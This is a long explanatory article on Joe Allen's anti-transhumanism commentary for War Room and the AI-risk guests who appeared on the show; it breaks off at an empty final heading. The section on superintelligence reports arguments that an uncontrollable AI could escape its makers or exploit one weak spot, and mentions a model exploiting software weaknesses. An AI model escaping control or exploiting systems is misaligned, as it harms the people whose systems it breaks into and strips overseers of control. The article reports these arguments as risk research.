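# Joe Allen and War Room's coverage of AI and transhumanism

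## The programme and its technology correspondent

War Room is a daily American political talk show, released as video and as a podcast. Steve Bannon, chief strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, has hosted it since October 2019. The show regularly covers elections, immigration, China and the economy, and from 2021 Joe Allen also covered technology regularly, with the title "transhumanism editor". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Allen opposes it and uses the word more broadly than its supporters do, to mean any merger of people with machines. His segments gave a populist and mostly pro-Trump audience regular coverage of artificial intelligence while it was still a niche subject in American politics.

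### Hours, channels and audience

Bannon records the show in a basement studio near the United States Capitol, for four hours on weekdays and two on Saturdays. For 28 August 2026, War Room's website listed three numbered episodes, the last of them number 5,625, plus episode 1,078 of a companion series called Battleground.

In November 2020 Bannon called for the beheading of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease official, and Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI. YouTube, Spotify, Twitter and Facebook then pulled *War Room*, according to *War Room (podcast)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia. YouTube cannot have removed the show's whole account at that point, because it did so only on 8 January 2021, after Rudy Giuliani appeared on the show and blamed Democrats for the attack on the Capitol.

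Bannon had another outlet for the show. Soon after its launch he had handed distribution to Robert Sigg, a Colorado media owner whose network, Real America's Voice, built a line-up of conservative hosts around it. By about 2022 the network was bringing War Room into as many as 8 million homes with Dish satellite television, according to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog. The show also streams on the video site Rumble and the social network Gettr, and Apple still carries the podcast.

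Eight million homes could receive the channel, but no reliable public figure exists for how many people actually watch or listen. The show's website calls it the "#1 Political podcast in the world" without giving numbers, though one chart service regularly ranks it among the top ten political podcasts in the United States. In March 2022 the show claimed 135 million downloads since its start, or roughly 75,000 for each of the 1,750 or so episodes that existed by then. That total counts a listener who downloads all four episodes in a day four times, and it leaves out everyone who watches on television or Rumble. Pod Engine's *Bannon's War Room*, a directory entry from June 2026, lists 16,146 ratings by American users of Apple Podcasts and warns that the number of ratings is not the number of listeners.

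War Room's audience may well be shrinking. Raw Story's *Pro-Trump network turns to 'secret weapon' to avoid slump* (2026), which summarises an NBC News report, describes falling audiences across pro-Trump media since the 2024 election. It gives no separate figure for War Room.

Bannon treats his audience, which he calls "the posse", as a workforce. In the broadcast of 10 April 2026, which StationLM's *Episode 5289* (2026) transcribes, a Republican National Committee member from Virginia asked the posse for donations and for text messages to Virginian voters ahead of a referendum, and Bannon asked where people could sign up for phone banks. The show also regularly asks listeners to call Congress, and its website promotes a free app, BillBlaster, that gives users legislation, voting records and "one tap calling" of elected officials. A few thousand people who phone the same offices on the same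 afternoon can get a politician's attention in a way that a much larger passive audience does not, so a download count would probably be a poor guide to the show's influence even if a good one existed.

### The accuracy record

War Room's listeners have heard many false claims on the subjects that researchers have checked. The main study is *Audible reckoning* (2023), for which Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examined 36,603 episodes of 79 political podcasts. War Room supplied 1,750 of them, the third-largest number of any series, according to the accompanying *Appendices for Audible Reckoning* (Wirtschafter, 2023).

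Software transcribed the audio, and Wirtschafter searched the transcripts for false claims in two ways. The first compared them with 17,061 entries from the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes. For each entry, a program moved a window slightly longer than the claim along the transcript and scored the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. Human readers checked anything that scored 0.5 or above. The second searched for words and phrases that tend to accompany false stories about the 2020 election and Covid, such as "stolen election" and "plandemic". At least two people reviewed each match, and a third settled disagreements. An episode counted against a show if the host endorsed the claim, repeated it approvingly, or let a guest make it unchallenged.

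Close to 20% of War Room's episodes contained at least one false or unsubstantiated claim, the highest share in the sample, compared with about 5% for the sample as a whole. Around the 2020 election, nearly 80% of its episodes, more than 130 in all, promoted stories of election fraud. The show also accounted for over a quarter of all the Covid claims that the coders flagged.

Most of the fact-checked claims that turned up in the podcasts were statements by conservatives, and a sympathetic listener might object that fact-checkers go after conservatives more often. If anything, though, the count is too low. The coders were fairly lenient, leaving out opinions and the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, and the program missed some matches because the transcription software got some proper names wrong.

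The 20% figure is a poor measure for judging Allen, however, because the data stop in January 2022, within about a year of his arrival, and neither word list contains terms about AI. The closest terms are "microchip" and "nanochip" on the Covid list, and Wirtschafter found that no podcaster in the sample, including Bannon, had endorsed the claim that vaccines contain microchips. The figure is a good reason to check this source's claims about AI one by one, but it doesn't measure how many of them are false.

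### From arena rigger to "transhumanism editor"

Before joining the show, Allen worked as a touring rigger, putting up lights and sound systems for "rock n' roll, country, rap, classical, and cage-fighting productions", according to the author biography in Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. He has a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied religion in the light of cognitive science and human evolution. The biography lists no training in computing. This background helps to explain why his commentary so often treats AI as a rival faith, and it means that his technical claims generally have to rest on other people's authority.

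Allen had been publishing articles since 2007, but writing became his main job only when the pandemic shut down live events. According to Gold's 2026 CNN profile, *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, he "packed up a survival bunker on wheels" and travelled the country writing about the dangers of new technology. His articles appeared in conservative outlets such as The Federalist and in Salvo, a magazine that covers bioethics, philosophy and transhumanism. Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* introduces Allen as the magazine's columnist and directs readers to a War Room segment about Elon Musk and the musician Grimes. Salvo also advertised another broadcast, in which Bannon and Allen discussed Allen's article on Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum.

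War Room most likely first invited Allen in 2021. He was living in a van when one of Bannon's producers called, and Bannon offered him a job as technology correspondent shortly afterwards. One episode summary puts the start in 2020, but press accounts from early 2026 put his time at the show at five years, which suggests he started in early 2021.

Allen's titles varied. Federalist Radio Hour's *Joe Allen On The 'Dark Aeon' Of Transhumanism* (2023) calls him "a producer and editor" for War Room, while the Lit Hub biography accompanying his book *Dark Aeon* (2023) uses the better-known "transhumanism editor". Bannon told Gold that Allen was "perfect for that audience", meaning working-class and lower-middle-class Americans. He cited Allen's background in theology, Southern mannerisms and way with a crowd, but did not mention expertise in machine learning.

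Allen's departure from War Room is harder to date. A podcast from January 2026 still gave him his old title, and Rephonic, a podcast database, lists him as a War Room guest on 14 January. On 19 February TIME published "The People vs. AI", which, according to Spitfire News, reported that Allen had left War Room to help start Humans First, a campaign group that launched in March. He therefore probably left between mid-January and mid-February 2026. He could have left earlier, since podcast hosts often read out outdated biographies, and Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026) reports Allen as saying that talks about founding the group had begun the previous summer.

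Allen kept appearing on War Room after he left the staff. He promoted the group's first tour there, and on 10 April Bannon told the audience about "Joe Allen's new group". By September, Smith (2026) was describing him in *AI loses a Dallas debate* as "formerly" the transhumanism editor. The change of role matters for reading the later broadcasts because Allen spoke as a member of Bannon's staff until early 2026 and as a guest after that, at first while promoting his own campaign.

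### Four terms

Much of the vocabulary in Allen's segments comes from the technology industry and its critics. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding and control. An accelerationist is someone who wants AI built as fast as possible and with few rules.

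The last of these is a political label as much as a technical one. Perrotta (2026) reports in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* that the journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI when she appeared on War Room in January 2026. She associated the "tech accelerationist" coalition with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and said the other three were united against it. The people Allen calls "doomers" are at the opposite extreme from the accelerationists and think advanced AI may bring collective ruin. Allen told Transformer that he had never been convinced of this, though he found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

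### What the evidence is worth

Allen's book, the broadcasts, their transcripts, and press profiles record what Allen and Bannon told their audience about AI. The book is the most reliable guide to what Allen thinks, because he had time to choose his words, but it dates from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. Most of the profiles date from 2026, when Allen was already well known, and their accounts of the early years rely heavily on what Allen and Bannon remember or choose to tell.

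The transcripts need the most care. Software produces many of them and garbles names. In the StationLM transcript of 10 April 2026, Bannon becomes "Stephen K. Bowne", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent becomes "Scott Besson", and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell becomes "a pal". The summary above the transcript is worse, because its errors look like facts. It lists "Michael Dell", the name of a computer billionaire, as a candidate for governor of Minnesota who sells discount pillows to the posse. This is evidently Mike Lindell of MyPillow, one of the show's sponsors. The page's list of notable quotations also misquotes Bannon's remark that AI is beyond a ticking time bomb as "AI is beyond it taking time bomb".

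A wrong speaker label is harder to spot than errors like these, and it does more damage. A transcript of the 22 October 2025 broadcast puts the words of Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, under Allen's name. Anyone who quoted from it without listening to the recording would attribute Tegmark's argument to Allen, who may not agree with it. For Wirtschafter's purposes, bad transcription meant only a few missed matches. But for establishing who said what, a machine transcript is at best a way to find the passage in the recording. If a quotation rests on a machine transcript alone, both its wording and its speaker are provisional.

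There is also no complete count of War Room's segments on AI. The closest thing to a survey is Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, from July 2026, which sorts commentators by their position and does not measure airtime. The show's website is little help because it files AI together with "Big Tech" and gives every episode on its front page the same blurb about "polling, economy, battleground states, and more". Episode titles are not much more useful. Of the eight episodes that aired on 27 and 28 August 2026, one has a technology company, Meta, in its title, and none has AI. The episode of 10 April has data centres in its title, but it also gave long stretches to a Virginia referendum and to protests in Ireland.

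A word search of the full set of recordings, like the one Wirtschafter ran for election fraud, could show how much of an ordinary week's listening was about AI, but nobody seems to have published one. The known AI broadcasts are good evidence of what Allen and the guests argued. But journalists, activists and the show's own promoters picked them out for being striking, so they are very weak evidence of how much airtime AI usually got.

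## Transhumanism and the singularity in Allen's book and broadcasts

In *Dark Aeon* (2023), Allen defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He writes that the merger now consists of billions of people using smartphones and will in time mean wiring human brains to AI. He ends the definition by calling transhumanism "a spiritual orientation" towards a machine that people have created and away from the God who created them. *The Darkside of AI* (2025), an Academy of Ideas video essay that takes Allen's side, quotes this claim in full.

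Allen's case against AI is based on this definition. He argues, roughly, that the people who build AI expect machines to surpass humanity, and that many of them want to merge with those machines. In his view, this expectation works as a religion, with AI as its god. He concludes that ordinary people have a spiritual and political duty to refuse, because AI products bring this religion into the lives of people who never chose it. He makes this argument in parts across the book, interviews, broadcasts and lectures, and some parts have much better support than others.

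### What counts as transhumanism

Allen describes transhumanism as a process that anybody with a phone takes part in, whatever they believe. Others have presented it as a view that a person can hold or reject. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, described it in 1957 as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thought of it as a belief and hoped that enough people would one day profess it. Humanity Plus' *Philosophy* (2023), a notice from a leading transhumanist organisation, likewise presents a humanitarian philosophy in which technology is a tool for overcoming human limits.

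Allen sometimes uses the word "transhumanism" more narrowly. In an interview summarised by Blaze Media, he called it a quest to go "beyond the human" through science and technology, a definition most transhumanists could probably accept.

Pacemakers are a problem for the book's definition. A pacemaker sits inside the chest and sets the heart's rhythm, which is a far more literal merger with a machine than holding a phone, yet hardly anyone would call a cardiac patient a transhumanist. Huxley's definition excludes pacemakers because they restore an ordinary heartbeat rather than transcend human limits. Allen could exclude them too, on the grounds that patients have no spiritual orientation towards the device, but that would also exclude most smartphone users.

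Allen distinguishes between using brain implants to heal and using them to enhance. He acknowledges the "obvious benefit" of a device that lets a paralysed patient speak to loved ones again. But he objects that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such devices, and Tom Oxley of its rival Synchron ultimately want to enhance healthy people. Transhumanists also regard restoring a patient's speech as medicine and enhancing a healthy person as transhumanism, but they welcome the enhancement.

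They differ again over chatbots that give advice, which a transhumanist would presumably see as one more tool. Allen told The Federalist's podcast in August 2023 that children taught by chatbots would learn that AI has most of the answers, and that it would become their mentor and trusted companion. That is at least close to the "orientation" in his definition. Asking a chatbot how to descale a kettle isn't worship, but a person who lets it decide whether to end a marriage may have given up something that Allen is right to care about.

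The wide definition includes phone use, which makes it easy to show that transhumanism is everywhere, but using a phone doesn't show that someone holds transhumanist beliefs. Allen didn't invent this wide usage. Musk often says that people with smartphones are already cyborgs, and Allen thinks Musk is "absolutely correct".

### What the technologists believe

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher, is the clearest believer. He predicts the singularity for 2045 and has written that after it there will be no distinction "between human and machine". Other evidence about Google is weaker. The claim that its co-founder Larry Page wants to build "a sort of digital god" comes from Musk's account of what Page, a business rival, had told him. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, said in 2021 that "we're creating God", but he also wrote a book warning about AI, in which he compares people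 facing a superintelligence to flies facing Einstein.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that humanity has two options. It can be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into an evolutionary side branch, or it can "figure out what a successful merge looks like". A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer for its main program and then stops running. Musk used the same image in a tweet, and Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains the term in connection with that tweet. Max Tegmark has also used Altman's post on War Room.

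People sometimes stop quoting Altman's sentence after the side branch, which makes one of two possibilities look like a forecast. The Nation (2026) and Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* both include the second half, though Truthdig argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the end of the human species.

The full essay is less sinister than the clipped quotation, and in some ways more useful to Allen. Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he thinks two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He doesn't welcome extinction, and he asks for worldwide coordination. He uses "merge" about as loosely as Allen does, for anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's charge doesn't fit the chatbot version, since such friendships don't make humans extinct, but it has some support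 in Altman's remark that humans will "design our own descendants". Altman also writes that the merge has already begun, that phones "control us", that he became extremely addicted to the internet, and that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Allen makes the same complaints, and he can quote the head of OpenAI on them without cutting anything.

Altman has since softened his public position. The Nation quotes a newer statement that he wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. But he is still spending money on a merge. In January 2026, Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported that he and OpenAI were backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer company with $252 million.

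Allen's claim about beliefs therefore holds for several of the most powerful people in the industry, but it is much less informative about the thousands who work for them. The leaders also do not share a single set of beliefs, as Allen concedes when he calls their visions of the future "all contradictory".

### Musk on War Room

Musk was an early target. In two broadcasts, probably in early 2022, Allen called him a "Trojan Tesla" with an army of robots hiding inside. Salvo's account of the segments lists what Musk was offering: an automated workforce, humanoid robots, a god-like AI that would threaten humanity, a brain chip to protect people from it, and an escape to Mars. The pairing of the AI with the chip is the most telling, since Musk has a commercial interest in both the danger and the protection.

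Another segment presented the work of the musician Grimes, Musk's former partner, as the artistic side of his programme. It argued that rule by technical experts rests on a new theocracy in which humans submit to machines. Her songs are poor evidence of what Musk believes, and his own statements are better. In 2018 he said that Neuralink's long-term aim was "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", perhaps within about a decade, so that people could keep up with machines more intelligent than themselves.

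Allen described Neuralink's implant fairly well in the 2023 Federalist interview. The company's engineers put implants in the motor cortex of a monkey named Pager, who learned to play the video game Pong with a joystick in return for banana smoothie. They recorded which brain signals went with which movements, unplugged the joystick, and let the signals alone control the game. Pager kept moving the disconnected joystick for a while and later played without one. Allen wrongly said that Musk bought Neuralink in 2015; Musk co-founded it in 2016. But he correctly warned that human trials were close, and the company implanted its first human patient in January 2024.

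By August 2025, when Allen hosted an hour of War Room himself, Musk had a new competitor in Altman's Merge Labs. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*, citing a Financial Times report of 12 August, valued the company at $850 million before it had fully launched. The race fits Allen's view that rivalry drives the merger of humans and machines. He told the podcast Hearts of Oak (2023) that there was no conspiracy as far as he could tell, because the parties compete and fight too much. He called the situation "worse than a conspiracy" because the lust for power behind it exists everywhere and would continue in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen even if the World Economic Forum vanished.

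### AI as a rival god

Allen writes that science is transhumanism's myth, calculation its ethic and technology its means of salvation. He calls it "still a heterodox religion", full of internal disputes. In a 2026 lecture at Georgia Tech, he made the point more crudely by cutting together clips of Altman and Marshall Applewhite, the leader of Heaven's Gate. Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in 1997, expecting to leave their bodies and board a spacecraft behind the Hale-Bopp comet. According to Allen, both men promise that humanity will shed the body and join superior beings. The comparison fits that promise but little else, since Applewhite's followers wanted to leave their lives behind and Kurzweil and his admirers want to live much longer.

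At First Baptist Church in Dallas that March, Allen told the congregation that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with the "religion of AI". Gold reports that Allen said he objects to treating AI as a god that knows better than people what is good and true, not to modern technology itself. That complaint is narrower and more defensible than the one in his book, which extends even to owning a phone.

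Transhumanists reject the religious label. On 15 October 2023, Humanity Plus hosted a debate between Allen and three of its allies: Max More, who wrote an early statement of transhumanist philosophy in 1990; Natasha Vita-More, who wrote the *Transhumanist Manifesto*; and Nell Watson, a lecturer on machine intelligence. The advertisement described Allen as Bannon's "anti-transhumanist attack dog". It also replied that technology "does not have to be worshipped like a religion to be useful", and traced transhumanism to the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the academic study of the future.

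This answer works for people who use technology as a tool, but much less well for Kurzweil, who offers an end to the present age and a life beyond the body. Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse*, also treats predictions of an AI apocalypse as part of an old human story about transformation and redemption. But Thelot concludes that such warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", and the same reasoning would apply to Allen's warnings. A prediction can sound religious and still come true, so its resemblance to religion doesn't show whether anyone should worry.

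Allen describes himself as "more agnostic than true believer" about transhumanist dreams, and told Blaze Media that god-like AI was probably a "sales pitch". His argument depends only on people obeying AI as if it were a god, not on transhumanist predictions coming true. AI-risk researchers' worst fears, by contrast, depend on the machines becoming extremely capable.

### The Gnostic frame

The book's title refers to Gnosticism, a group of religious movements from the first centuries AD. Many Gnostics taught that a lesser, ignorant god had made the material world and that souls could escape it through secret knowledge. Their myths call certain divine beings Aeons, and the fall of one of them, Sophia, leads to the creation of the world. Allen emphasizes that a famous humanoid robot is also named Sophia.

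Allen told Hearts of Oak that Gnosticism inverts the Christian story and that transhumanism then inverts the Gnostic one. The steps can be reconstructed as follows. Christians believe that a good God made a good world, which later fell. Gnostics see the world as a prison and its maker as the jailer, and they seek escape through spirit. Transhumanists see the ageing body as the prison, but they seek escape through matter and expect to have made a god by the end of history.

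This reading sheds light on Kurzweil but is weak as history, because similar ideas can arise without one descending from the other. Huxley's "man remaining man" also shows no contempt for the body. Allen himself says that transhumanism and Gnosticism are not the same thing, and that he doesn't see Gnosticism (the transcript has "narcissism") in everything.

### Covid as a step towards the merger

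Allen treats the pandemic as a push in the same direction. He told Hearts of Oak that transhumanist ideology was already "poking through into our reality", and gave mRNA vaccines as an example. He is making both a biological claim and a social one, and the biological one is wrong. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making one protein of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The cells then break the instructions down. The vaccine leaves no machine in the body and does not rewrite a person's DNA. Tal Zaks, then Moderna's chief medical officer, was using a metaphor when he spoke of hacking "the software of life".

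Allen himself mocks the alarm over nanobots in the vaccines and calls many of the stories about vaccine injuries "hooey", though he insists that the vaccines did real harm. They do have a recognised but rare side effect, myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that mainly affects young men, but this medical risk has no bearing on transhumanism.

Allen's claims about society are better supported. Work, school and worship moved onto screens, and many governments made people show a vaccine pass to enter public places. People who got used to one digital pass may well accept another. But governments generally accepted vaccines that did not use mRNA, such as AstraZeneca's, for these passes. Most also later dropped the passes, which counts against the view that such controls only ever tighten. Allen also cites Klaus Schwab, who called Covid an "opportunity" to speed up the "convergence of the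 physical, digital and biological worlds". The quotation shows what Schwab hoped to make of the crisis, but not that he caused it or got what he wanted.

### Kaczynski and the duty to refuse

Allen found "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski's manifesto online in the late 1990s. Kaczynski was a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. In *Dark Aeon* Allen writes that "Uncle Ted made more sense than any peacenik or techie cares to admit."

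The strongest idea Allen shares with Kaczynski is that a technology can begin as a choice and become a necessity. Kaczynski pointed out that the car was optional at first, but cities grew around it until many people could no longer manage without one. Allen sees the same thing happening with phones, digital money and digital identity. Once taking part in society requires a technology, he writes, "rejection is no longer an option". This is the hardest part of his case to dismiss, and it does not depend on a god or a singularity.

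Allen's remedy is far milder than that of Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down the industrial system. The book's appendix, "My 55-Point Plan to Stay Human", includes saying hello to the neighbours, buying a flip phone and keeping borders secure. He told Hearts of Oak that people have two things to rely on, their deepest spiritual qualities and an obstinate habit of saying no, which they had plenty of chances to practise during the pandemic.

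Allen's remedy doesn't fit the problem he describes, because a flip phone won't get anyone out of a technology that society has made compulsory. He partly admits this when he asks how someone who refuses digital currency is supposed to buy things once everybody else uses it, and says he has no definite answers. Yet in the Federalist interview he predicted that American consumers would make most of the ethical decisions themselves. He suggested they ask whether the user or the company gets more out of a product, and where it leads in the long run. Those are good questions for people who can still refuse a product, but law and organised politics are the more logical answer for people who can't. By 2026 Allen was touring the country to build a movement.

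### The inverse singularity

Allen's newer idea is the "inverse singularity", a point at which human intellect and creativity collapse because people rely on AI for information. He had the rough idea by 2023, when he told The Federalist that the world might end up more like *Idiocracy*, a comedy film about a future of very stupid people, than like *The Matrix*. He worried most that children would never master the skills that have kept civilisation going, and that the machines would then fail.

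Allen's singularity, unlike Kurzweil's, could happen even if machines stopped improving. People who use AI more would practise less, lose skill, and so need AI more. That is plausible for any skill that fades without practice. The case for a general collapse is much weaker, because people may learn other things with the time they save, and schools and employers can insist on unaided work.

His historical evidence is also weak. He told The Federalist that television made children dumber in the 1960s and 1970s, but average scores on American intelligence tests rose in those decades. Those tests don't measure some things Allen cares about, such as attention and independence of mind. Still, this is the most testable of his big claims. Researchers could compare people who rely heavily on AI with similar people who don't, take AI away from both groups, and see whether a gap opens and keeps growing.

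### A similar charge from the left

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they consider influential in Silicon Valley. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism (More's optimistic version of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Gebru and Torres also compare these ideas to a secular religion, and argue that promises of utopia and threats of extinction give powerful people an excuse to build whatever they like. Globaia's outline of the TESCREAL bundle lists More, Allen's opponent in the 2023 debate, among the leading extropians, so both critiques apply to him.

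Gebru and Torres's politics are very different from Allen's. They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and want more attention paid to the harm AI does now, especially to minorities and the environment. Allen describes transhumanism as the end of a long assault on borders between nations, races, religions and sexes, and between people and machines. In *Dark Aeon*, he predicts a humanity that is "transnational, transcultural, transgender, transracial" before it is transhuman. He told Hearts of Oak that a true liberal would find it very difficult to resist transhumanism, because liberals dislike the constraints of tradition and even of the body. He acknowledged left-wing arguments against it, but said they were mainly about billionaires directing human evolution.

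Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that Gebru and Torres's concept of TESCREAL treats separate philosophies as one movement. The transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh called the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory. Brennan's objection applies even more to Allen, because his definition takes in everyone with a smartphone. The second objection applies less to him, because he denies that there is a conspiracy and warns his own side that nationalists, libertarians and religious fundamentalists are also embracing the technologies he fears.

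## Superintelligence and the AI-risk researchers on the show

The AI-risk researchers who came on War Room from September 2025 had a different fear from Allen's. They think a company may soon build a superintelligence it couldn't control, which could then kill everyone. Allen shared much of their alarm but was never convinced of the last step.

### Tegmark and the superintelligence statement

Max Tegmark appeared on War Room on 22 October 2025, the same day that the Future of Life Institute, the campaign and research group he leads, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. They include Bannon; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI; and Susan Rice, Barack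 Obama's national security adviser, who disagrees with Bannon on most other issues.

The show opened with clips of technology leaders who are building AI, then turned to Tegmark, their critic. War Room listeners need little persuading to distrust Silicon Valley, but Tegmark had to persuade them to support a specific demand. He began with public opinion.

He said that under 5% of Americans want a race to superintelligence. His institute had surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. About 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, while 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. The sample is large enough, but the 5% option combined speed with a lack of regulation, so anyone who wanted the United States to win the race under sensible regulation would have had to pick another answer. The survey is therefore good evidence that few Americans want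 unregulated development, but weaker evidence that few want a race.

Tegmark also compared AI with medicines. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, and American AI companies faced no equivalent test. The comparison is a good argument for requiring approval before release, but the signatories are asking for more. Drug companies may invent a new compound and try it on a few volunteers, whereas a ban on development would prevent the equivalent of the compound from being made. Tegmark's side can fairly reply that a small trial is no protection against a machine that might escape from it. But that makes the first condition very hard to meet, since there is no accepted way to prove that a machine is controllable without building something close to it.

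Tegmark's most useful point for the audience was the distinction between AI tools that people can control and superintelligence, which they could not. Someone can reject superintelligence and still keep the tools. That is much easier to defend than the position in *Dark Aeon*, where owning a phone already counts as part of the merger. But rejecting only superintelligence would leave in place most of what Allen dislikes, including a chatbot that brings up a lonely child, because that is a controllable tool in Tegmark's sense.

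The line is hard to draw in practice because companies train general-purpose models, and a model that gets better at one job often gets better at others that nobody had in mind. War Room covered an example the following April.

In early 2026 Tegmark's institute brought together activists and political figures from the left and right in New Orleans, an effort that led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration that March. The declaration repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and adds demands that have little to do with extinction, such as legal liability for AI companies and limits on the concentration of power. This broader list suits a populist audience better because someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still support nearly all of it.

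### Would Beijing stop?

For Bannon, who has campaigned against the Chinese Communist Party for years, the obvious difficulty with a ban is that Chinese companies may carry on and win if American ones stop. Tegmark argued that the Party has its own reasons to prevent superintelligence, because it wants control above all and would not tolerate an AI it could not control.

Tegmark's argument has some merit. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and they are quick to discipline technology companies that become too independent. But those rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users, and a government can value control without believing that it is about to lose it. In September 2025, a month before Tegmark's appearance, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly described superintelligence as his company's goal, and Beijing did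 not visibly object. The same argument would also apply to Washington, which presumably doesn't want an uncontrollable AI either but has let American companies try to build superintelligence.

The case for racing is also incomplete, because the country that builds a superintelligence first wins nothing if nobody can control it. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who spoke to Allen that September, compares the contest to two drivers racing off a cliff. Once both see the cliff, he argues, neither has any reason to cheat on an agreement to stop.

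That holds only if both governments are sure that superintelligence would be a disaster. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and otherwise expects a decisive military advantage, might well keep going. The systems developed on the way to superintelligence are also useful for hacking and choosing targets, so governments gain from speeding up until they are very close to building it. Tegmark and Miller have a strong argument against wanting to win the race, but a much weaker one that it would be easy to call off. Any treaty would need inspections that let each side check the other's data centres.

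### Soares, Miller and the conservative version

Allen's guests in September 2025 also included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares belongs to the most pessimistic wing of AI-risk research. He explained his reasoning that month on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

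Soares argues first that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers write the training procedure, which then adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can read the system's aims off the numbers. Soares adds that intelligence may have thresholds, so a system could suddenly become far more capable. He also borrows from computer security, where software that works well in daily use can still fail when a clever attacker finds its one weak spot. A superintelligence would be a cleverer attacker than any its makers had faced, and the first serious failure could be fatal, leaving them no second try. He therefore wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

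Much of this depends on the thresholds. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many small failures before a large one and can learn from them, but the lessons from weaker systems may not carry over if it improves in a leap. Soares's first step is the least controversial. War Room's audience heard it again in April 2026, when Allen explained that engineers now grow a "digital brain" instead of writing each ability by hand.

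Miller spoke to Allen during the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where he had given a talk on superintelligence to an audience that included Trump administration staff. He had noticed that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he brings up extinction, because they find it too speculative or distant, so he covered it quickly and spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area, husbands would stop being breadwinners, and families would live on welfare from AI companies. He likened the spread of AI systems to immigration across an undefended digital border.

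The comparison with immigration is right in one respect, since software can copy itself much faster than people can have children. But each copy needs a computer that somebody owns and pays to run, so a government that wanted to limit the number of copies could start with the data centres. The prediction about work follows almost by definition if a machine can do every job more cheaply than a person. The prediction about marriage is a much bigger guess, because it depends on most young people preferring a machine as a partner.

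Miller overstated the agreement among experts. He told the conference that every head of a major AI company has warned of extinction, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is a clear exception. He also said that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think extinction is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. That is still alarming, but it is far below Miller's own estimate of well over 50%.

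Miller also disagrees with Allen about human enhancement. He objects to replacing humanity, but he doesn't share Allen's objections to much of what might improve it. He accepts modest genetic selection for health or intelligence, and he advises a company that uses AI to match couples who want to marry and have children. Miller is agnostic, and when some AI-risk campaigners accused him of playing on religious fears he didn't share, he answered that his side had been too dismissive of religious people to reach them. Both men describe superintelligence as a false god, though only Allen's case depends on the comparison.

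Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes the opposite criticism of the industry. On another conservative podcast, Conservative Review's *AI Hype vs. Reality* (2026), he argued that language models are "autocomplete on steroids" that waste capital and energy and add little to productivity. That is hard to reconcile with later events. By April 2026 an Anthropic model had found and exploited serious weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. But Marcus's complaint about the capital and energy the industry uses doesn't depend on his view of what its models can do.

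Marcus and Soares can appeal equally to a listener because both criticize the same companies. Soares fears that the labs will succeed, while Marcus thinks they have oversold what they have built.

Some guests came from Washington policy groups. Rephonic lists Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network alongside Allen on a January 2026 episode about the Pentagon's partnership with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI.

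### Bannon and the labs

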